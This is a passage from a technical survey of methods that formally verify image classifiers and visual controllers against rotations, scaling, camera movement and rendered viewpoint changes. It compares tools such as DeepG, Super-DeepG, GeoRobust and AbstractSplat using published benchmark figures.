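Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The larger of two CGT networks classified 32.2 percent of the unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 17.4 percent for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Cohen and colleagues used a network without geometric training that classified 59 of 100 images correctly, but the two networks differ in other ways besides training.

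Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image. With ordinary training, the bounds for rotations of up to 2 degrees covered the full 180-degree range of steering angles. With CGT, they spanned 5.43 degrees on average. CGT's average error on unaltered images was 5.36 degrees, compared with 6.07 for ordinary training and 4.85 for ordinary training with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons to prevent overfitting.

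The order of preprocessing matters for this proof. The software crops each camera frame to 640 by 280 pixels, then resizes it to 200 by 66, which shrinks the height more than the width. The rotation appears to apply to the resized image. If so, a "2-degree" rotation tilts horizontal lines in the original frame by about 2.7 degrees and vertical lines by about 1.5, a distortion that tilting the camera would not produce.

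Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network for fast, loose bounds works better than applying precise bounds to a network trained without them, but this is an option only for someone who can retrain the network. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without CGT, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV, using steps of 0.0002 degrees, proved 19 percent of 100 test images robust to 10-degree rotations. Steps ten times finer raised this to 23 percent, and steps a hundred times finer gave no further improvement, while the time per image grew from 5 to 443 seconds. Their own tool, which bounds the whole rotation at once, proved 65 percent, so the network itself isn't the obstacle.

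In exact arithmetic, smaller and smaller steps should eventually close that gap, but rounding may prevent this. If FGV computes in single precision, the default in PyTorch, a rotation by 0.000002 degrees moves a source point near the edge of the image by less than the spacing between neighboring representable coordinates.

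## Rotation, translation and scaling: bounding the whole transformation

For a fixed original image, the value of each pixel in the rotated image depends only on the angle. A verifier can therefore bound the curve of pixel value against angle directly, instead of bounding each step of the computation. DeepG, a program Balunović and colleagues released in 2019, divides the parameter range into pieces and finds one straight line below the curve and one above it for each pixel and each piece.

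The pixel at (12, 5) in the earlier example shows how much tighter this can make the bounds. For angles between 2 and 4 degrees, applying interval bounds to each operation gave [0.30, 0.95]. The true value rises almost in a straight line from 0.45 to 0.71, so two parallel lines 0.0004 apart, a tenth of a brightness step, can enclose it.

A program can evaluate the curve at only finitely many angles, but the bounds must hold at every angle.

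### Fitting, checking and shifting a line

Let g(φ) be the pixel's value at angle φ. DeepG looks for the line wφ + b that stays below g with the smallest average gap. (It finds the upper line in the same way.)

It begins by evaluating g at randomly chosen angles and fitting the best line that is nowhere above the sampled values. This is a linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly. Balunović and colleagues give an example with angles from 0 to 0.785 radians (45 degrees) and five samples:

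| Angle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.9φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The line doesn't exceed the curve at any of the five samples, but it isn't a lower bound. At an angle of 0 it equals 1.07, and no pixel value can exceed 1. The set of images it describes at that angle therefore doesn't contain the unrotated image. More samples make such violations smaller, but samples alone can't rule them out, because the curve might dip between any two of them.

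DeepG's next step limits how large the violation can be. Let r(φ) = g(φ) − (wφ + b) be the gap between the curve and the line, which should never be negative. Suppose that r changes by at most L per unit of angle, so that L is a Lipschitz constant for r. Cut the range into N equal pieces and evaluate r at the center of each. Every angle is within width/(2N) of some center, so r can't fall below its lowest value at the centers by more than

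L · width / (2N).

For L = 2, a width of 0.1 and N = 10, this margin is 2 · 0.1 / 20 = 0.01, and doubling N halves it. If the lowest value of r at the ten centers is −0.03, then r is at least −0.04 everywhere, and lowering the line by 0.04 makes it a true lower bound.

DeepG gets the same kind of guarantee with pieces of unequal size. It keeps splitting the piece that could contain the worst violation until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. In the example, the tolerance is 0.02 and the search returns a violation of 0.08. Finally, DeepG lowers the line by their sum, 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

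DeepG computes L by using intervals to bound the formula for the pixel's derivative. These intervals are loose too, but this matters less because the program can compensate for an L twice as large as necessary by doubling N, whereas a loose interval for the pixel itself is passed directly to the network. The derivative doesn't exist at angles where the source point crosses from one grid cell into another. Batten and colleagues prove that the largest derivative inside the cells is still a valid L, so a program can bound each cell separately and take the largest result.

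The bounds are sound whichever random samples are drawn. An unlucky draw gives a badly tilted line, which the last step then has to move a long way, so the bound is loose but correct. Balunović and colleagues also prove that with enough samples, the average gap comes as close as desired to the smallest possible, apart from the tolerance. This tightness result holds only with high probability.

With several parameters, such as an angle and a scaling factor, the line becomes a plane and each parameter adds a term to the margin. DeepG can also include contrast and brightness in the same function. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses linear bounds for the harder case where several objects in a controller's view undergo different transformations.

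### What DeepG could prove

In the tests where linear rules for each operation had proved 14, 23 and 12 percent of MNIST images robust to small translations, scalings and shears, DeepG proved 90, 75 and 38 percent. Balunović and colleagues also compared it with interval bounds on larger changes. They drew 100 test images for each dataset, discarded those that the network already misclassified, and tried 100 random transformations of each remaining image to look for failures. The table gives percentages of the remaining images. (Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.)

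| Test | Failure found | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

For CIFAR-10 rotations, the proofs and failures together account for 98.6 percent of the images, leaving 1.4 percent undecided. With rotation and shear combined, about 40 percent remain undecided, even though the changes are much smaller.

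The share of images that DeepG can prove robust depends on how the network was trained. For translations on MNIST, DeepG proved robustness for 12 percent of the images with ordinary training, 46.5 percent after training on randomly translated images, and 77 percent when the training also included adversarial pixel noise.

Reducing the tolerance helps up to a point. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5 percent, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the proved share from 54.8 to 96.5 percent and added only a tenth of a second. Reducing it to 0.00001 and using 100 times as many samples raised the share to 98.2 percent but took 46 seconds instead of 1.2.

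For a residual network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG's bounds led to proofs for 91.1 percent of the images, compared with 1.3 percent for intervals. On larger networks such as this one, most of the time went into verifying the network. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds per image, and verification took another 528 seconds.

### Two lines instead of one

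A single line fits badly where the curve bends. As the angle increases from 0 to 6 degrees, the example pixel brightens from 0.2 to 0.8 at 4.7 degrees, then darkens to 0.63. The best upper line starts at 0.2, touches the peak and reaches 0.97 at 6 degrees, where it is too high by about a third of the full brightness range.

Batten and colleagues replace each line with a piecewise-linear bound. The upper bound is the minimum of two lines, and the lower bound is the maximum of two lines. For the example pixel, the second upper line falls from the peak to 0.63, which makes the upper bound almost exact.

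The lower bound doesn't improve, because the highest of several lines forms a valley, and no valley fits under a peak better than the straight line between the curve's endpoints. At 4.7 degrees that line gives 0.54, but the pixel's value is 0.8. More lines bring the bounds closer to the curve's convex hull (the smallest region without dents that contains the curve), but never inside it. For this pixel, the average distance between the bounds falls from 0.17 to 0.13. Splitting the angle range at 4.7 degrees would remove both errors, but the curves for other pixels bend at other angles.

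To find the two lines, the program first computes ordinary linear bounds. It places the break in the upper bound at the sample farthest above the lower line, then solves one linear program for each side of the break. Each line must bound the samples on both sides. After the Lipschitz correction, both lines hold over the whole range, so the verifier can impose them together.

The algorithm printed in the paper returns the largest violation found at a sampled point, but the true maximum can be higher by up to the tolerance. For the correction to be sound, an implementation has to add the tolerance before shifting the bound, as DeepG does. In one of the experiments the tolerance is 0.01, so omitting it could make the bound wrong by two and a half brightness steps.

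Batten and colleagues tested both kinds of bound on 50 MNIST images, using a single query for the whole parameter range and a 30-minute limit. Their verifier, Venus, encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program and can use several constraints per pixel. On a convolutional network, adding the second line raised the share of images proved robust from 20 to 48 percent for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0 to 32 percent for small translations. On a six-layer fully connected network, it led to few additional proofs but many more counterexamples. For shearing, the share of images with counterexamples rose from 16 to 68 percent. The second line made little difference on a two-layer network, because that network was robust only to changes so small that the pixel curves were nearly straight.

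The advantage of pairs of lines over single lines also shrinks when the range is already divided into pieces. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, divided into ten pieces, DeepG had proved 87.8 percent. With Venus, single lines raised this to 90.8 percent and pairs of lines to 92.9 percent. For CIFAR-10 rotation with shear, the three figures were 54.2, 65.0 and 66.0 percent, so nearly all of the gain over DeepG came from the stronger verifier and from giving it the valid range of each pixel.

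### Closed formulas on a graphics processor

Cohen and colleagues return to single lines but compute them so quickly that the range can be divided into many more pieces. Their tool, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's three steps but replaces the linear-programming solver and the repeated splitting with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The formula for the fitted line relies on the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise the program could raise it. Suppose it touches the sample at angle φ_p. Only the slope is then unknown. Every sample to the right of φ_p sets an upper limit on the slope, and every sample to the left sets a lower limit. The average gap changes linearly with the slope, so the best choice is one of the limits: the highest allowed slope if φ_p is below the average sampled angle, and the lowest if it is above.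 The program tries each sample as the touching point and keeps the line with the smallest average gap. (The paper prints the two cases the wrong way round. Following it literally would give looser bounds, but not unsound ones, because the last step corrects any line.)

In DeepG's example, the slopes from the sample at 0.1 to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. A line through the first sample stays below all the others only if its slope is at most −0.9. Choosing −0.9 gives 1.07 − 0.9φ again, without a solver. With two parameters, the line becomes a plane that touches three samples, so ten samples give 120 triples to try.

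For the shift, Super-DeepG divides each range into N equal pieces, evaluates all the centers together and applies the margin L · width / (2N). It uses a separate L for each piece, which tightens the margin further. In the MNIST rotation tests, the largest L was 29 per radian, so for a range of 1 degree and N = 250 the margin is at most about 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness step. The equal grid needs more evaluations than DeepG's selective splitting, but they can run in parallel. This advantage weakens as parameters are added, because d parameters require N^d centers.

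Super-DeepG performs these calculations in a custom auto_LiRPA layer placed before the network. auto_LiRPA then propagates the linear bounds on the pixels through the remaining layers like any other linear bounds, so the network needs no changes.

### Proofs and running times

Cohen and colleagues compared the two tools on the networks that came with DeepG, using the first 100 test images of each dataset and equivalent precision settings. The table includes all 100 images, even those the network misclassifies without any transformation.

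| Test | Correct when unaltered | Proved, DeepG | Proved, Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30°, in 1° pieces | 98 | 98 | 98 | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30°, in 6° pieces | 98 | 86 | 86 | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, translation up to 1 pixel | 99 | 98 | 98 | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10°, in 1° pieces | 74 | 65 | 65 | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
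| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 79 | 69 | 75 | 248.13 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, shear up to 2% | 72 | 69 | 69 | 278.29 | 0.71 |

Of the 74 CIFAR-10 images that the network classifies correctly, 65 (87.8 percent) were proved robust to rotation, which matches DeepG's original result. For MNIST rotations split into 1-degree pieces, both tools proved robustness for every image for which this was possible.

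The 526-fold speedup in the first row comes from both a better algorithm and better hardware. DeepG doesn't support GPUs, so it ran on a 20-core CPU, while Super-DeepG ran on an Nvidia V100 GPU. Cohen and colleagues also say that DeepG was slower on their machine than in its original paper. The verifiers also differ, which may account for some of the six extra proofs in the scaling test. With only 100 images, a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

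Fitting each line to ten samples was enough. On CIFAR-10 rotations, using ten instead of 1,000 cut the time from 7.58 to 1.90 seconds with no loss of proofs. In the same test, the interval-based FGV stopped improving at 23 percent, as described earlier. It also levelled off well below Super-DeepG in other tests on networks without certified training:

- MNIST, rotation up to 30°: 70 percent for FGV and 98 percent for Super-DeepG;
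- CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1%: 24 and 75 percent;
- CIFAR-10, shear up to 2%: 23 and 69 percent.

On networks trained to suit FGV's intervals, the two tools are much closer. Cohen and colleagues tested these networks on 10,000 images, choosing the number of pieces for Super-DeepG so that both tools proved about the same share. For CIFAR-10 rotations, Super-DeepG needed 1,600 pieces and FGV 100,000, but they took about the same total time, so Super-DeepG spent about 60 times as long on each piece. On MNIST, FGV was far faster, taking 0.002 seconds compared with Super-DeepG's 0.17.

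The hardest test used the Tiny ImageNet network mentioned earlier, which classifies 59 of the 100 images correctly. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, split into pieces of 0.02 degrees, Super-DeepG proved 18 images robust and took 3.73 seconds per image. FGV proved 10 and ran out of GPU memory when the pieces were made smaller. For scaling of up to 2 percent, Super-DeepG proved 36 images robust and FGV proved 35. For shear of up to 2 percent, they proved 48 and 47. Super-DeepG was about three times faster in both cases. Cohen and colleagues report no search for misclassified rotations, so the 41 correctly classified images without a rotation proof may include both real failures and images for which the bounds were too loose.

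### Better bounds or smaller pieces

The piecewise-linear method adds a second line for each pixel instead of dividing the parameter range. Batten and colleagues argue against dividing it because every piece requires another run of the verifier. A mixed-integer solver can take many minutes per query, so adding the lines takes less computation than running another query. Super-DeepG can divide the range into many pieces because its verifier only propagates linear bounds, which is fast.

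For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees in 6-degree pieces, the piecewise method verified 91 of 100 images in 28.3 seconds each. Super-DeepG verified 86 with pieces of that size, in 1.14 seconds. With 1-degree pieces, it verified all 98 that the network classified correctly, in 0.40 seconds. The total time fell because the smaller pieces also allowed it to use fewer samples and a much smaller N.

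Narrow pieces work well because they contain fewer bends. Near the corner of an MNIST image, a source point moves about two pixels during a 6-degree rotation and can cross several grid lines. During a 1-degree rotation it moves a third of a pixel and often crosses none.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues couldn't run the piecewise method because it depends on the mixed-integer verifier, so they used the published figures, which were measured on an ordinary processor. Batten and colleagues also describe their ten pieces as 3 degrees wide, which would cover only half of the range from −30 to 30 degrees. The 6-degree figure assumes that the pieces cover the whole range.

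### Searching the network's output directly

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats the transformation and the classifier as one function of the transformation's parameters, without bounding either the pixels or the network's layers. The function's value is the margin of the classification, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the margin is positive over the whole parameter range, the classifier is robust.

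The tool GeoRobust looks for the lowest classification margin by running the network on transformed images. It evaluates the center of the parameter range, divides the range into thirds and repeats this in selected boxes, favoring those with a low margin at the center and large ones that it has hardly explored. The method extends DIRECT, a 1993 optimization algorithm that doesn't require the Lipschitz constant. GeoRobust selects more boxes in each round than DIRECT does, because a graphics processor can evaluate many images almost as quickly as one.

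GeoRobust needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture. Wang and colleagues applied it to 18 ImageNet classifiers, combining rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling of up to 10 percent and translations of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. The most robust classifier was a vision transformer with 230 million parameters. It classified 85.6 percent of the unaltered images correctly and 65.6 percent under the worst transformation found. GeoRobust reported 58.2 percent of the images as verified, using about 1,360 network evaluations and 10.5 seconds per image.

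The word "verified" has a weaker meaning here than in DeepG. GeoRobust estimates the lowest possible classification margin as

lowest value found − largest slope observed × half the sum of the best box's side lengths.

This resembles the Lipschitz correction, but the largest slope between tested points can underestimate the true maximum slope. Suppose the classification margin is 1 at every tested angle. All the observed slopes are then 0, the estimate is 1, and GeoRobust declares the image verified. But the margin could fall to −1 and rise again between two tested angles. If it can change by 100 per degree, this takes only 0.04 degrees. In the single-parameter tests, GeoRobust made 244 evaluations on average, which would be about a quarter of a degree apart if spread evenly over a range of 60 degrees.

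The estimate also considers only the box with the lowest value found, although the true minimum may be in another box. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest value found is within K · (T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true minimum, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the combined function. Enough rounds will therefore get as close to the minimum as required, but a user who doesn't know K can't tell how many are enough. With four parameters, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many rounds.

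DeepG needs a Lipschitz constant only for the pixel formulas, where the derivative is easy to bound. Computing a deep network's smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and practical upper bounds tend to be too large to give a useful margin.

Wang and colleagues report 74.8 percent verified accuracy for GeoRobust on CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 62.5 percent for DeepG. The DeepG figure comes from earlier publications and is for a much smaller network. GeoRobust's figure equals the accuracy under a grid search with 2,000 evaluations per image, which they treat as the correct answer. As with the color changes, a grid search gives only an upper limit on what a sound verifier could prove. The agreement is therefore better evidence that GeoRobust is good at finding the worst transformation than that it is a sound verifier. For one ImageNet classifier and all three transformations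 combined, GeoRobust gave the same 46 percent as a grid search with 100,000 evaluations, in 4.5 seconds instead of 251.

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) takes a similar approach with H²V. This method replaces several parameters with one position along a Hilbert curve, a continuous path that fills the whole parameter box. A short step along the path can cover a relatively long distance in the box, so a Lipschitz constant no longer limits how much the function's value can change. H²V instead uses a Hölder constant, which limits the change in proportion to the nth root of the step when there are n parameters, and refines its estimate of this constant during the search.

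Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a local minimum and wrongly report that a network is robust. They give conditions under which this can't happen, and rely on heuristics elsewhere. They found no incorrect results on problems from the verification competition or on SoundnessBench, a collection of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The method handled residual networks with up to 152 layers, vision transformers and video classifiers. Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound and leave it out of their comparison.

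## Camera movement and rendered scenes

A rotation angle within the picture is convenient for a verifier, but engineers usually know a movement's limits in physical terms. A camera mount may twist by a degree, or an aircraft may fly 10 centimeters to one side of its planned path. Stating a property in these terms requires the verified function to include the geometry that connects the camera's pose (position and orientation) to the picture.

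### How a turning camera moves the pixels

In a pinhole camera, the standard model of an ideal lens, each pixel records the light that arrives along one ray. Let (x_c, y_c) be the center of the image and f the focal length, measured in pixels. The ray for pixel (u, v) goes u − x_c horizontally and v − y_c vertically for every f forward.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this model to work out where each pixel of a new view appeared in the old one. Suppose the camera turns to the side by an angle ψ, a movement called yaw. Measured from the old orientation, the ray of the new pixel (u, v) has

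- a sideways part of (u − x_c) cos ψ + f sin ψ,
- a vertical part of v − y_c, as before,
- a forward part of D = f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ.

The old image plane lies at a forward distance of f, so scaling the ray by f/D gives the source point:

u₀ = x_c + f · [(u − x_c) cos ψ + f sin ψ] / D
v₀ = y_c + f · (v − y_c) / D.

Bilinear interpolation around this point then gives the pixel's new value, as it does for a rotated picture.

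In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with a focal length of 43 pixels, a yaw of 5 degrees makes a middle pixel take its value from a point 3.8 pixels to its right, and a pixel at the right edge from 4.3 pixels to its right. The yaw also shrinks objects at the right edge, where a column of pixels covers a strip of the old image 3.3 percent taller than itself, and enlarges objects at the left edge, where the strip is 2.4 percent shorter than the column. A square sign therefore becomes a trapezoid. Rotation, scaling and shear can't produce this shape from a square, because they keep parallel lines parallel.

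A transformation of this kind is a homography. It maps straight lines to straight lines and has the general form

u₀ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)
v₀ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃),

where the nine numbers depend on the camera movement. For rotation, scaling and shear within the picture, the denominator is always 1.

The formula for a turning camera holds for any scene, since a turn about the center of the lens doesn't change which rays reach it. But when the camera moves to a new place, near objects shift more than distant ones. A homography then describes the change only if everything in view lies in one plane, such as a road surface or the face of a sign. Durand and colleagues also assume that the lens is known, so that software can remove its distortion first.

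The worked formulas for translations assume the plane is the ground below the camera. If the camera is at height z and moves sideways by Δy, the picture shears by a factor of Δy/z. This works for a runway or a road marking, but an upright sign facing the camera would slide across the picture without shearing. The general formula can handle the sign if the user supplies its plane.

### When the denominator reaches zero

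DeepG and its successors need a Lipschitz constant to turn a finite number of samples into a guarantee for every angle. During a yaw, the source point moves horizontally at a rate of

f · (f² + (u − x_c)²) / D²

pixels per radian. This rate has no upper limit as D approaches zero. D reaches zero at a critical angle, where tan ψ = f/(u − x_c) and the new pixel's ray runs parallel to the old image plane without ever crossing it.

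In the example, the source point for a pixel at the right edge moves by 0.83 pixels per degree at first and by 0.89 pixels per degree at 5 degrees. At 70 degrees the rate is about 640 pixels per degree, and the critical angle is 72 degrees. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees in their tests, while their yaw ranges extended to 20 degrees at most. They exclude the critical angle when they compute the Lipschitz constant. Excluding that single point wouldn't help if a range included angles on both sides of it, because the rate grows without bound near it. The method works only for ranges that stay clear of the critical angle.

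On such a range, both the horizontal and the vertical rate are largest at one of the two ends, so a program can compute them directly. The Lipschitz constant for the gap between a pixel's value and its bounding line is then at most the sum of three terms:

- the steepest slope of the bounding line,
- the largest horizontal brightness gradient times the largest horizontal rate,
- the largest vertical brightness gradient times the largest vertical rate.

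The sum may be too high, because the maxima can occur at different angles, but this only adds computing time. A constant that is too low can make the bounds unsound. This is an easy mistake to make. Durand and colleagues' code had left out the first term, which an April 2026 entry in their list of corrections adds. They use the constant to compute piecewise-linear bounds for each pixel, then pass these bounds to the verifier Venus.

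### Digits, traffic signs and runways

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust for the first network of each dataset.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (rotation within the picture), up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down), up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
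| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertically, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and sideways movement, which give the highest figures, are ordinary rotation and shear under the assumptions above. Training often includes such changes.

For yaw on MNIST, the proved share falls from 76 percent for a range of 1 degree to 57 percent for 3 degrees, 25 percent for 5 degrees and zero for 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy for wide ranges is input splitting, so loose bounds, rather than mistakes by the network, may partly explain the zero.

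For traffic signs, 178 of the 600 queries timed out and none of the others ended in a proof.

Some of the difficulty comes from the edge of the picture. In the 5-degree example, about 4 of the 28 columns show a part of the scene that the original image doesn't contain, so the program has to fill them in. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, filling with black gave proofs for 34 percent of the images, while repeating the edge pixels or reflecting the image gave 42 percent. At 5 degrees, all the fillings gave between 7 and 9 percent. Reflection didn't help with the traffic signs. None of these fillings is what a real camera would record, because only a wider original photograph would contain the real pixels.

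Durand and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell a pilot whether a runway is visible. It takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and is right on about 91 percent of its test images. They could certify only 16 percent of the images for translations of 10 centimeters and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. The training included random rotations and perspective changes but no method aimed at provable robustness. The translation figure depends on the camera's height. If the scene is modeled as a flat plane at ground level, moving the camera 10 centimeters sideways at a height of 1 meter shifts the top and bottom rows of the image by 1.6 pixels in opposite directions. At 100 meters, the shift is 0.016 pixels.

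### Bounding a renderer

A flat plane can't represent a scene in which objects have depth and hide one another. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, instead bound the output of a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. Their scenes consist of Gaussian splats, soft colored blobs that another program has fitted to photographs or other images of a place. To find the color of a pixel, the renderer

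1. converts the position and shape of every blob to the camera's coordinates,
2. projects the blobs onto the image plane and records their depths,
3. computes how opaque each blob is at this pixel, which requires inverting a 2 by 2 matrix that describes the blob's projected shape,
4. blends the colors from front to back.

AbstractSplat replaces the single camera pose with a range of poses and computes linear bounds on each result. The auto_LiRPA method handles the sums, products and exponentials, but matrix inversion and depth sorting needed new rules.

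The textbook formula for the inverse divides by the matrix's determinant. For a thin blob the determinant can be close to zero, and its bounds then make the quotient enormous. AbstractSplat starts from the inverse X₀ of a matrix in the middle of the range and uses the series

X⁻¹ = X₀(I + E + E² + E³ + …), where E = I − XX₀.

Each term involves only sums and products. The tool stops after a chosen number of terms and adds a bound on the remainder. For example, if X is the number 0.8 and X₀ is 1, then E is 0.2 and the first three terms add up to 1.24. The remaining terms total at most 0.2³/(1 − 0.2) = 0.01, so the inverse lies between 1.23 and 1.25. Its exact value is 1.25. The series converges only if E is small enough, and otherwise the tool splits the range of poses. In an example with 2 by 2 matrices, the series reduced the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, while sampling gave a width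 of 0.66.

Sorting blobs by depth can loosen a verifier's bounds when two blobs may change places. Suppose a red and a green blob, each with an opacity of 0.5, cover the same pixel at nearly the same depth. The red blob contributes 0.5 to the red channel if it is in front and 0.25 if it is behind. A verifier that bounds the sorted list has to allow either blob in either position. It may therefore count the red blob in both, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

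AbstractSplat avoids the list by comparing the blobs in pairs. The weight of blob i is its opacity aᵢ multiplied by a factor for every other blob j. This factor is 1 − aⱼ if j is nearer to the camera and 1 otherwise. When the depths are known, the result is the same as with sorting. When they are uncertain, the red blob's weight lies between 0.25 and 0.5, which is the exact range. The bounds still allow both blobs to have a weight of 0.5 at once, which is impossible because one of them must be behind the other.

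Li and colleagues prove that the bounds contain every image the renderer can produce from the given range of poses. They measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds as a distance in red, green and blue, which can be at most 1.73. The table compares the average gap with the variation they saw at randomly chosen poses. The units of length differ between scenes.

| Scene | Blobs | Camera position | Image size | Time | Gap, computed | Gap, sampled |
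|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5 | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Garden | 524,407 | ±0.05, one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The bounds are loose, mainly because the blending step multiplies many uncertain factors. In the bulldozer and garden scenes, they allow at least one pixel to be any color. Using smaller pieces tightens the bounds slowly. For a scene with a pine tree, increasing the number of pieces from 100 to 200 reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes. These experiments bounded only the images, and adding a network after the renderer would loosen the bounds further.

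An earlier method for scenes made of triangles gives tighter average bounds for some larger camera movements, but it is slower and can't handle rotation. Both guarantees apply only to the digital scene, so they don't cover a new building or a different shadow at the real airport.

### Certified pose estimates from known shapes

If the object in view has a known outline, its geometry can replace the fitted scene. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, consider flat targets made of polygons, such as runway markings and road signs, in black-and-white images. They compute a sound image enclosure, which marks every pixel that the target might cover from any pose in a given box.

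The program first bounds the sines and cosines of the possible angles, then follows each corner of the target through the camera model. It represents the sets of possible values as polynomials in shared variables, so each corner's position stays linked to the pose. This gives a small region of the image for each corner. The program then draws the smallest convex shape around the regions belonging to each polygon and marks all the pixels inside. The marked pixels include every pixel where the target could appear, and may include others.

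The program can use these enclosures to infer the pose from an image. It divides the poses under consideration into boxes and computes an enclosure for each box in advance. When an image arrives, it discards the boxes whose enclosures are incompatible with the image, after allowing for noise. Within a remaining box, a corner's position is a linear function of the pose plus a bounded error, so the pixels where the corner could be give linear inequalities on the pose. Combining the inequalities for all the corners shrinks the box further without excluding the true pose.

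In a simulated landing, with the painted number 30 as the target, the first step left about 42 of 5,979 boxes. The second reduced this to 0.16 percent of the pose space, and the two steps took 2.8 seconds per image. For 138 real images of a vehicle sign, the final set averaged 5.54 percent of the pose space, or 1.17 percent after basic noise removal, and it always contained the true pose. These percentages make the pose seem more tightly bounded than it is, because a pose has six coordinates, and narrowing each one to a third of its range already leaves only 0.14 percent of the volume.

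Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff use an event-based camera, which detects changes in brightness and is especially sensitive to edges. The guarantee assumes that the target is visible, that the number of noisy pixels is limited, and that the camera never misses the target's edges. Fog could break these assumptions.

Unlike the method above, *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate the pose, but generates the network's training images from the same kind of geometry. The generator is also structured as a neural network, but its weights come from the focal length and the target's corners instead of from training. The paper derives a bound on the pose network's error that holds if the target is fully visible, the noise stays within a set limit and only poses close to each other produce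 the same image. A symmetrical sign can look the same in two orientations, which violates the last condition, so the permitted poses must exclude such cases.

### Several moving objects and a controller

A controller's actions change what its camera records next, so a proof about a single image isn't enough. The verifier has to work out which images the system's possible states can produce, which actions the controller can take in response, and which states can follow, then repeat the process from those states.

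*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* does this for three simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, an arm with two links. In Acrobot, the first link rotates by an angle θ₁ about a fixed joint. The second link rotates by θ₂ and moves with the end of the first, which is at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁) if the first link is r pixels long. No single rotation or translation of the whole picture reproduces the motion of both links.

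The method therefore gives each part its own image and mask. The mask is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere, with fractions at the edges from interpolation. If a part has color y and mask value α at some pixel, drawing it over a background b gives αy + (1 − α)b. For a black link on a white background, a mask value between 0.2 and 0.5 gives a pixel between 0.5 and 0.8. The program draws the parts one after another this way. DeepG computes linear bounds on each transformed image and mask, and a modified version of auto_LiRPA's method bounds the products and propagates the resulting bounds through the controller. Bounds on the equations of motion then give a box that contains every possible next state, and the process repeats from that box.

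The method produced useful boxes several steps ahead for controllers with six fully connected layers. With images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the picture took between 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot. The boxes grew looser with every step, especially for Acrobot's second link. They were also looser for larger images, but each image size had a separately trained controller, so the image size may not be the cause. The larger restriction is that someone must divide the view into parts and write down how each one moves, which is easy for a simulator but not for a street scene.

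### Learned generators in front of the network

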